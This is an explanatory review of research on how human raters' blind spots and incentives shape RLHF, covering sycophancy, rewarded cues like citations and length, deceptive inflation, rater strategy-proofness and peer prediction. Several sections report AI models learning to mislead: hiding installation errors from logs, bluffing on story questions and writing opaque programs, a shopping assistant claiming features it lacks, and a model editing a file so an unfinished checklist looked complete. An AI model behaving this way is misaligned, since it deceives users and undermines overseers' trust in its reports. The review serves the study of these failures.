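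A rater who can't check an answer may fall back on signs of effort or expertise. For example, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on answers from AI systems that search the web. Users preferred longer answers and answers with more citations. The researchers used language models to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Irrelevant citations predicted users' votes almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285 in a Bradley-Terry model. Users seem to have rewarded citations without checking whether they supported the claims.

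Researchers who judge scientific answers show a different pattern. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Length had no significant effect. Expertise may explain the contrast with the public votes, since a researcher can tell when a citation is padding. But the two groups also saw different questions and AI systems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

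Cues such as length are hard to interpret because they often accompany real quality. A longer answer may be padded or more complete. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes on a comparison website run by the French government. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. The same increase in length was associated with 8% higher odds, and in vocabulary variety with 17%. Adjusting for all the features they measured moved 36 of 116 language models by at least ten places in the ranking. If those features only distracted voters, the adjusted ranking should match independent tests of ability better than the raw ranking does, but comparisons with such tests did not show this.

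Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoided the problem by rewriting answers to change one feature while keeping the content roughly the same. They made answers longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more list-like, and asked people to choose between the versions. On average, people slightly disliked the altered ones. Yet in a sample of reward-model training data, when only one of two answers had a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Those answers may often have had better content too, so raters could have had good reasons to choose them. The reward models nonetheless favoured the altered answers far more than people did.

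A cue can mislead a reward model even if it didn't mislead the raters, as long as it appears more often in the answers they chose than in the ones they rejected. A small imbalance may be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight tendency towards longer answers in the original comparisons.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests that these cues can mislead even raters who are trying to be careful. Its evaluators used a detailed scoring scheme over three rounds, but still took dense answers and long lists of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. Density also made errors and contradictions harder to see, which makes it harder for raters to find out that they have judged an answer wrongly.

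### Agreement with the user

Raters may also prefer answers that agree with what the user already believes. Developers call it *sycophancy* when a language model agrees with a mistaken user. Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't a fault in itself. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge both how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

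They applied this to votes from Chatbot Arena; to HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices released by Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and to Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
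| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, however, voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral or personal claims. In HH-RLHF, excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35 if the answers differed in no other way.

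Shapira and colleagues prove that the average score depends on the average of these gaps, which can't be determined from the number of pairs that agreement wins alone. Suppose a user states a false belief and raters see ten pairs, each with one answer that agrees and one that corrects her. In nine pairs, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, a gap of 0.41. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is so plainly wrong that 99% prefer the correction, a gap of 4.60 the other way. The average is slightly negative, so agreement loses overall despite winning nine pairs out of ten. A few comparisons in which raters can clearly see the error can outweigh many in which they can't. When the researchers tested public reward models on questions with a false belief added, agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

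Raters could favour answers that agree with the user because they think agreement is kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Only the second reason is an inability to judge. Shapira and colleagues suggest a way to tell how much shared misconceptions matter. People who rate answers to their own questions always share the user's beliefs, while independent raters often don't, so these misconceptions should produce more bias in the first group. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where voters write their own prompts, fits this prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people dislike being told they behaved badly. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to both the people who asked the questions and strangers.

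## What happens when an AI is trained on the judgements of raters who cannot see everything?

Rating errors matter more once a developer uses the ratings to choose between answers or to train an AI. Choosing the top-rated answer favours answers that raters overrate, and training then produces more answers like them. If the AI also has information about its work that raters lack, training can reward it for making the work look good even when that makes the work worse. The mathematics behind this is fairly secure, but the experimental evidence is weaker because the best-known experiment had serious flaws and the experiments used small models.

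### Choosing the top-rated answer

Suppose a rater scores ten equally good answers, and her errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top-rated answer is the one with the largest error in its favour, so on average it scores about 1.5 more than it deserves. With 100 answers, it scores about 2.5 more.

The ten answers here are equally good, so the only harm in choosing the top-rated one is that the developer overestimates its quality. If quality varies, that choice also tends to get the developer a better answer. When quality and rating errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated of ten answers is on average 1.1 better than a typical one and overrated by another 1.1, so half of the apparent improvement is real.

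Selection can do harm when the scoring errors come from something in the answers, such as a confident tone. Suppose half of an AI's answers are correct and score 1. Of the wrong answers, one in twenty is convincing enough to score 2, and the rest score 0. The developer draws several answers to each question and returns the highest-scoring one.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the returned answer is wrong |
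| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 92% |

Ten draws usually include a correct answer and often include no convincing wrong one, but a hundred draws nearly always include a convincing wrong one. A developer who looked only at average scores would miss this, because correct answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for this. Let *g* be 1 if an answer has some feature, such as being wrong, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *U* be the share of possible answers that score no higher than this one. Returning the best of *N* answers then changes how often the feature appears by

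*N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1)).

The covariance is positive if answers with the feature tend to rank near the top. As *N* grows, *U*^(*N*−1) approaches zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the result depends more and more on those answers.

In Shapira and colleagues' tests with false beliefs, drawing more answers made agreement with the user more common where the reward model scored agreement higher on average, and less common where it scored corrections higher. A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing with false beliefs, and the researchers calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. But the developer would need a reliable way to detect this agreement, and training might also exploit the detector's mistakes.

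An uninformed student faces a similar problem, known as the curse of acceptance, in which getting a place is itself a bad sign about the school. But unlike ranking schools, training on ratings changes the options being judged. If raters share a tendency to overrate some recognisable feature, the AI can learn to produce it, and each round of training then gives raters more of the answers they overrate.

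### Judging a job by its log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a rater who sees only part of what an AI did.

1. The AI carries out a task, which produces a sequence of events *s*. The *return* *G*(*s*) is what that sequence is really worth to the rater.
2. The rater sees only some observations *O*(*s*), such as a log file.
3. She forms a belief *B*, which gives a probability to each sequence *s′* that could have produced those observations.
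4. She values what she saw at its average return under that belief, *G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s′* | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s′*), where the sum runs over all the sequences *s′*.
5. She compares pairs of runs by these values, following the Bradley-Terry model.
6. The developer treats her comparisons as if she had seen everything. With unlimited data, the reward model learns *G*_obs, up to an added constant, and training maximises that instead of *G*.

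The rater in this model is sincere and calculates expected values perfectly. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

In one example, an AI has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that lets other software use the graphics card. Installing the drivers is worth 1, and a working copy of CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5, or 6 if the AI suppresses the error message. Half of all attempts succeed. The rater sees only the log. If the log shows that the drivers were installed and doesn't mention CUDA, she thinks it equally likely that the AI stopped there, for a total of 1, or that it failed to install CUDA and hid the error, for a total of −5. She therefore values that log at −2.

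| What the AI does after installing the drivers | True average return | Average return as the rater sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but it appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training therefore teaches the AI to hide errors, even though the rater dislikes this and suspects it may be happening. Honest logging would score higher only if the rater were more than 5/6 sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

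Once the AI has learned to hide errors, a silent log always means a hidden failure, so her estimate of even odds is no longer correct. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if she knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, but they consider this unrealistic.

Greater suspicion can cause a different problem, so it isn't a general remedy. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The AI should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater would value that log at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging any error is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore favours making an attempt that will probably fail, to show that nothing is hidden.

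### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define these two problems in terms of the rater's errors. The *overestimation error* of a run is the amount by which *G*_obs exceeds *G*, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which *G* exceeds *G*_obs, or zero if it doesn't. They then compare the behaviour that training produces with the truly best behaviour.

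- *Deceptive inflation* means that the average overestimation error is higher and the behaviour looks better to the rater. In the first example, hiding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5.
- *Overjustification* means that the average underestimation error is lower and the true return is lower too. In the second example, the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0, while the true return falls from 1 to −2.5.

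In overjustification, the AI gives the rater a more accurate picture, which is usually good, but gives up too much to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Their definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require an AI to intend to deceive anyone.

They prove that if training goes wrong in this model, at least one of these two problems must occur. The reason is short. Averaged over many runs,

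apparent return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error.

Suppose the trained behaviour looks better than the truly best behaviour but is really worse. The overestimation error minus the underestimation error must then be larger for the trained behaviour. So either the overestimation error has gone up, which is deceptive inflation because the behaviour also looks better, or the underestimation error has gone down, which is overjustification because the behaviour is also worse. (Both can happen at once.)

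The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It doesn't predict how large the loss will be, which depends on how much the rater misses and how easily the AI can exploit those gaps.

### If the developer knows what raters believe

A developer who knew what raters believed could interpret their choices better. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of a ball, because the hand seemed to be grasping it. A developer who knew this could have counted their approval in favour of grasping the ball rather than holding a hand in front of it.

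Modelling the rater's beliefs correctly doesn't always recover the true return. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI switched off error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only the average return of these two kinds of success. If she thinks they are equally likely, a return of 11 for both fits her choices exactly as well as 1 for success with error messages on and 21 for success with them off. An AI trained on the second pair of returns would still hide its errors.

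The method does work in another example. The AI installs the programming language Python and then its add-on NumPy. By default, the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails, so a log that is silent about NumPy could mean that the installation succeeded or that the AI never tried it. The developer can use other runs with unambiguous logs to work out the value of stopping after Python. Suppose the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means success, and her choices show that she values it 4.5 more than stopping after Python. The developer divides 4.5 by 0.9 and learns that a working copy of NumPy is worth 5.

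In Lang and colleagues' theorem, the general condition for inferring the return function is that no two candidates differ by an amount that averages to the same constant under every belief the rater might form. Differences that are themselves constant are harmless because they don't change which behaviour is best. When the condition holds, a small error in modelling the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. Lang and colleagues also simulated raters in four settings based on these examples. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three settings, though they attributed one of these successes to luck.

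Lang and Forré describe a rater's belief as a list of features and how strongly she thinks each is present, since real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. This description also covers a rater who can read every line of a proof but can't tell whether it is correct. Suppose she believes that all tidy proofs are correct and all untidy ones are wrong. The developer can't tell from her choices whether she cares about tidiness or correctness, because she thinks the two always go together. If the developer also shows her short proofs that she can check, including tidy ones that are wrong, her choices can reveal which she cares about.

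The developer would still need to know which features raters have in mind and what the raters believe about each answer. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify this exactly. They prove that a looser model of the raters is enough if it can represent everything the exact one could. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

### An experiment with human raters

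In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to test whether ordinary training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect.

In the first task, a language model read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The raters were 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the story. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements.

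For the story questions, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Raters judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

| | Stories, Arena reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programs |
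| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in share of outputs that raters judged correct (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Change in share that really were correct | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

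With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. They don't seem to have tried less hard. On the stories, they used the full three minutes both before and after the AI was trained. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after the training and wrote slightly more tests.

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on running a few tests. One faulty program passed all four tests that its rater wrote but only 27% of the full set.

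In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report an experiment that rewarded true correctness instead. An answer about a story earned a reward only if it was right, and a program only if it passed every available test (34 on average). Correctness improved, while raters' approval rose only slightly or fell. Their acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect, and that training doesn't inevitably produce it.

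### Flaws in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, were trying to build on this work when they found problems in its code. The code never gave the story to the reward models for the story questions, so they had no basis for identifying the right answer. It gave the language model only about the first 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. In their own runs of the original code, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

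They then repeated the training with the Arena reward, this time giving both models the full stories and using a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't test the task-specific reward or repeat the part with human raters.

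Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting long texts is common in training software and that many companies can't afford to avoid it. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model, because real raters with little time can't check every answer against a long source.

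The second point is reasonable in itself, but the raters in this experiment had the story. The language model was trained to score well with a reward model that had less information than they did. The language model usually lacked the facts too, so it learned to bluff, whereas the AI in the CUDA example hides something it has observed. The story results show that training can produce misleading arguments when neither the AI nor the reward model has the information needed to answer correctly. They are poor evidence about a system that could earn a higher score by being correct.

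The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

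### An assistant that knows more than the customer

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that is closer to Lang and colleagues' theory, because the AI has information that the user lacks. A shopping assistant sees a table of product features, while the customer sees only prices and asks whether a product has a certain feature. The researchers compared a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction. They tested it on the cheapest product in each scenario, where the incentive to give good news is strongest.

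| What the assistant's table shows | Assistant claims the product has the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common in the test, so an assistant that always claimed the product had the feature would have been backed by its table 33% of the time. Before RLHF, 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature were backed by its table. Afterwards, only 39% were, which is barely better than always making the claim, so a customer who hears "yes" from the trained assistant learns almost nothing.

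Liang and colleagues also used the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers as a measure of its beliefs. These probabilities stayed fairly accurate after training, even though the model's claims to customers no longer matched them. The problem therefore seems to lie in what the model reported, much as in the CUDA example.

The experiment shows what happens when developers reward satisfaction before the customer has found out whether the product works. Hired raters differ from customers because they are often told to check facts and don't care whether the news is good. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between the two groups. They consider it established that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they find the evidence about hired raters much less clear. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI traced a worsening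 in a model's behaviour to too much weight on short-term preference signals.

### How far this applies to current models

Wen's and Liang's teams both trained models with about seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. It isn't clear whether larger models would mislead raters more or less. A more capable model can answer more questions correctly, so it can more often get good ratings without bluffing, as the repeat of the story experiment suggests. But it can also do more work that raters can't follow and produce more convincing arguments for wrong answers.

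*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that, in a study of 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues, training after the initial stage and the wording of instructions increased persuasiveness far more than model size did. Developers can therefore make a fairly small model much more persuasive, though the study doesn't show that ordinary raters train models to mislead. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examines misalignment that may arise when developers train directly for persuasiveness. It used language models in place of human listeners and didn't test larger models, so it doesn't show whether size matters.

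Automatic checks make a bigger difference. Developers can now grade many programming tasks by running tests, and many mathematical ones with a proof checker. The reward then doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, so a confident tone doesn't raise it. If the reward still favours bad answers, Shapira and colleagues would call that a fault in how the developer specified the check.

But automatic checks can also miss things. Wen and colleagues used an automatic reward for programs, chosen because their raters tended to run only a few simple tests. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between one rater's verdicts and another's (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and raters' verdicts (0.49). In the theory's terms, the two tests correspond to the log, and a program that fails the other 32 looks as good as one that passes them all. Rewarding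 only programs that passed every test removed much of the problem. So the result still applies to automatically graded tasks, to the extent that the checks cover too little or the AI can tamper with them. Lang and Forré mention an experiment in which a language model altered a file so that an unfinished checklist seemed complete.

A proof checker leaves less room for this, as long as the formal statement matches what the developer meant. Medical advice, essays and research plans often have no complete check, so developers still depend on human raters or on AI judges, which may share the raters' blind spots.

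Many tasks also mix the two. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the language model only for choosing the right answer about a story, it chose correctly more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and left many raters unsure. The reward did not depend on the explanation, which readers would need to judge the answer for themselves.

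## Would a rater gain by misreporting, and can that be prevented?

The raters discussed so far tried to say which answer was better, even when they couldn't tell, but others may have a reason not to try. A rater who cares how the AI will behave can often pull it towards her own taste by exaggerating, and one who cares only about her pay can save effort by guessing. Developers can reduce both problems, but their methods assume either that raters know what they prefer or that somebody can check their judgement.

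### Exaggerating to move the average

Suppose three raters want an AI to show different amounts of caution, which they put at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on some scale. Each wants the result to be as close as possible to her own number. If the developer averages honest reports, the AI ends up at 0.53. The third rater can do better by reporting 2.0, because

(0.2 + 0.5 + 2.0) / 3 = 0.9,

which is exactly what she wants. The first rater could then report −1.9 and bring the average down to 0.2, and the third could raise her number again. Limiting reports to between 0 and 1 weakens the incentive without removing it. The third rater would report 1 and get 0.57.

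If the developer takes the median instead, the AI ends up at 0.5. The third rater can't raise it, because any report above 0.5 leaves the median unchanged. A report below 0.5 would make the result worse for her.

A rater who compares answers can't report a score such as 2.0, but she can still exaggerate. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater with a mild preference picks her favourite only somewhat more than half the time. If she picks it every time, her preference looks much stronger than it is.

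### What strategy-proof training would require

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each rater has her own reward function, a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Each rater labels a fixed set of comparisons. A training method is strategy-proof if, whatever labels the others give, no rater can expect to get an AI she likes better by labelling as though her weights were different.

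Existing methods fail this test. Suppose Nia values only detail and Omar values only warmth. Answer *a* has 0.5 of each, while answer *b* has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. A developer who adds up the two rewards chooses *a*, because its total is 1 and *b*'s is 0.75. If Nia labels as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, the apparent total for *a* falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses *b*. Nia's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Omar's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a similar example for a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

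One strategic rater can do far more damage than this. Suppose nine other raters each get a reward of 1 from *a* and nothing from *b*, while Nia gets 0.1 from *b* and nothing from *a*. Answer *b* also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. If Nia labels as though that feature were worth 10 to her, *b* wins and the total true reward falls from 9 to 0.1. This happens only because the method lets her claim a stronger preference than the other nine actually have combined. A tighter limit on each rater's weights would contain the damage.

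### Why preventing it has a price

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if a voting rule uses no chance, has at least three possible winners, and never lets a voter gain by lying, then it always follows one fixed voter. A strategy-proof rule that uses chance can only follow a randomly drawn voter, choose between two options fixed in advance, or mix these methods.

Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any such vote into a training problem in which each option is a possible answer to one prompt. A strategy-proof training method would then give a strategy-proof voting rule, so the theorem applies to training methods too. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, and an eleventh answer is worth 0.99 to each of them. The eleventh answer has a total reward of 9.9, but a method that follows one rater, fixed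 or random, picks that rater's favourite, which has a total reward of only 1. With *k* raters, a strategy-proof method can do about *k* times worse than the best policy, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

The theorem does not apply to Deferred Acceptance because each family cares only about its own child's school. Raters all get the same AI, so this exception does not cover those who care about how it behaves.

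### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get round the theorem by assuming that the developer can raise or lower any feature of the AI's behaviour without changing the others. The choice for each feature then becomes a separate vote between more and less of it. Their method has four steps.

1. Estimate each rater's weights from her labels alone.
2. Work out the range of weights that her labels leave plausible.
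3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and repeat this for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the policy whose worst-case reward over all these medians is highest.

If the developer could see the weights directly, this would be exactly strategy-proof. A rater who wants longer answers already counts on the side of "longer", and claiming to want them desperately doesn't move the median any further. But the developer has to estimate the weights, and a slight preference for length may come out as a slight dislike by chance. That gives her a small reason to exaggerate. Her possible gain is at most of the order of

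κ√(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons she labels, and κ is larger when those comparisons cover the AI's possible behaviour poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound.

Ignoring coverage, the loss in total reward is at most on the order of √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*). Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must label four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the total number of labels rises eightfold.

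The first term also depends on the median taste being close to the average taste. The proof assumes that adding raters brings the two together, which is true if tastes are spread evenly around the middle but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters mildly want longer answers, with a weight of 1, and 40% strongly want shorter ones, with a weight of −4. The median is 1 and the average is −1, however many raters there are. The assumption about features is also strong, because a developer usually can't add detail to an answer without making it longer.

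Another approach is to charge or pay raters so that misreporting no longer benefits them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such proposals for combining several people's reward models. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications.

### When ordinary training already protects honesty

Raters can exaggerate only if their labels show how strongly they feel. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study raters who always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. They assume that people's preferences depend linearly on known features and that the AI faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. Under these assumptions, ordinary RLHF has the same average effect on each person as a lottery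 that draws a rater for each choice and follows her label. The lottery is strategy-proof because a rater who lies about a pair only raises the chance of getting the answer she likes less.

The menu argument from school choice also applies here. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a mechanism of this kind is strategy-proof if and only if it gives every rater her favourite from a menu of AI behaviours that her own report can't enlarge.

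The result applies to an AI that chooses each answer about as often as raters did. Developers often train the AI to favour the top-scoring answer more strongly than that, and raters can then gain by lying even if labels show only which answer a rater prefers. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a finding by Siththaranjan and others that standard RLHF implicitly uses the *Borda count*, a voting rule that in effect ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Suppose three raters rank three answers in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, and two rank them *b*, *a*, *c*. The two pretend that *c* is better than *a*.

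| | Honest labels | Two raters lie about *a* and *c* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* against *b* | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| *a* against *c* | 5–0 | 3–2 |
| *b* against *c* | 5–0 | 5–0 |
| Total wins for *a*, *b*, *c* | 8, 7, 0 | 6, 7, 2 |

The lie makes *b* the top-scoring answer, which is what the two raters wanted.

A drawback of following randomly drawn raters is that it ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss has no upper limit in the worst case, where a few people care a great deal about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. That pattern didn't arise in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models, and the loss in them was limited.

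### Raters who don't know what they prefer

All these results assume that each rater knows her own reward function. Kleine Buening and colleagues generate honest labels from that function, so an honest rater can be noisy but not systematically wrong about what she wants. If a rater mistakes tidiness for correctness in a proof, a strategy-proof method will still count her preference for tidy proofs.

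Honest labelling may not be a rater's best strategy if other raters know more. Suppose a majority of three raters decides which of two medical answers to reward. Pat always votes for *x* out of habit. Quinn is a doctor and always votes for the correct answer. Rosa can't judge the answers, but she thinks *x* is correct with probability 0.6 and wants the correct answer to win.

Rosa's vote matters only if Pat and Quinn disagree, which happens only when *y* is correct. If she votes for *x*, which she believes is correct, *x* always wins and the result is wrong 40% of the time. If she votes for *y*, Quinn's vote decides and the result is always right. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof for people who know which one they want, but Rosa should vote against her belief. She is like an uninformed student under Deferred Acceptance, whose choice also matters mainly in cases that should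 change her mind.

### Checking paid raters

Most paid raters probably have little stake in how the AI turns out, so the employer's main worry is that they won't put in enough effort. The obvious remedy is to check some of their work.

Liu and colleagues analyse checks by experts, who relabel a sample of comparisons. A rater's disagreement with an expert isn't proof of carelessness, because tastes differ. On a pair where careful people split 60–40, a careful rater agrees with an equally careful expert

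0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of the time, and a rater who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time. On three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to judge reasonably well how careful she was. If she produces 1,000 labels a week, the company might as well have the experts do the labelling, and somebody would then have to check the experts.

Test questions with known answers avoid this problem if the right answer is clear. But an employer can write them only where somebody can judge the answers, and a rater who learns to recognise the test questions can make an effort only on those.

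Liu and colleagues prefer to show raters some comparisons twice. Let η be the share of comparisons a rater treats carefully, and let δ measure how much a careful rater wavers. The chance that she gives the same label both times is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

If raters always repeat their answers when they are careful, a rater who is always careful repeats her answer on 100% of pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats hers on 90%. The method needs no experts, and differences of taste between raters don't matter.

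This consistency check works less well on close calls. In the small *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment, people repeated their slight preferences only 58.6% of the time. Even if all of them were fully careful, a rater who was careful 80% of the time would repeat slight preferences about 57% of the time, which is hard to tell apart from 58.6%. A rater can also pass the check perfectly without reading anything, by always choosing the longer answer. The model doesn't account for this because it assumes that careless raters choose at random.

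The company must also decide how pay should depend on the checks. It could give a bonus to raters who pass a threshold, or pay in proportion to the measured score. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company sees the quality of the work directly. With *n* checks, the shortfall from this ideal shrinks like 1/*n* under proportional pay, and no contract can improve on that rate. Under the threshold bonus, it shrinks only slightly faster than 1/√*n*. Quadrupling the checks therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter with proportional pay, but only to a little less than half with the bonus.

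Test questions and repeated questions don't suit ordinary ChatGPT users, who sometimes see two answers and click on the one they prefer, because the company can't choose their questions or ask them to judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li (*Users as Annotators*, 2025) point out that these users are well placed to judge answers to their own questions but have no duty to be careful. They propose taking the two answers from models of different strength and measuring how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. If careful users pick it 70% of the time, somebody who picks it 60% of the time over many votes looks about half attentive, since random clicking would give 50%. Filtering out inattentive users improved training in their experiments. It could also remove people who sincerely prefer the weaker model's style, and it would keep a user who always clicks on the more polished answer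 if the stronger model usually writes it.

### Paying raters to predict one another

If nobody can check the work, an employer might pay raters for agreeing with one another. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows why simple agreement is a bad measure. In its example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one with probability 0.54. If she is paid for matching that buyer's report, she gains by saying that her own experience was good.

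Their remedy, *peer prediction*, pays her according to how well her report predicts the next buyer's. If she reports a bad experience, the system gives a 0.54 probability that the next buyer will report a good one. If she reports a good experience, that probability is 0.71. The system then pays her the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the next buyer actually reports. By their calculation, if her experience was bad, honesty earns her −0.69 on average and lying earns −0.75. Adding a constant makes the payments positive. The system does the calculations, so she only has to report her experience.

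This protection is weaker than strategy-proofness, because honesty is best only if the other raters are honest too. If everybody always reports a good experience, nobody gains by reporting anything else. Each rater then earns ln 0.71 = −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when all are honest, so the raters would do better by colluding. The designer also has to know how often each kind of product produces each kind of experience.

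Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, also from 2004, doesn't require that knowledge. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how common every answer will be. She earns more if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted, and more if her own predictions are accurate. In the example above, a buyer with a bad experience expects 46% of others to report one too, while buyers with a good experience expect only 29%. She should expect "bad" to be more common than the average prediction, and so expect to earn more by reporting it honestly. The guarantee holds for very large groups.

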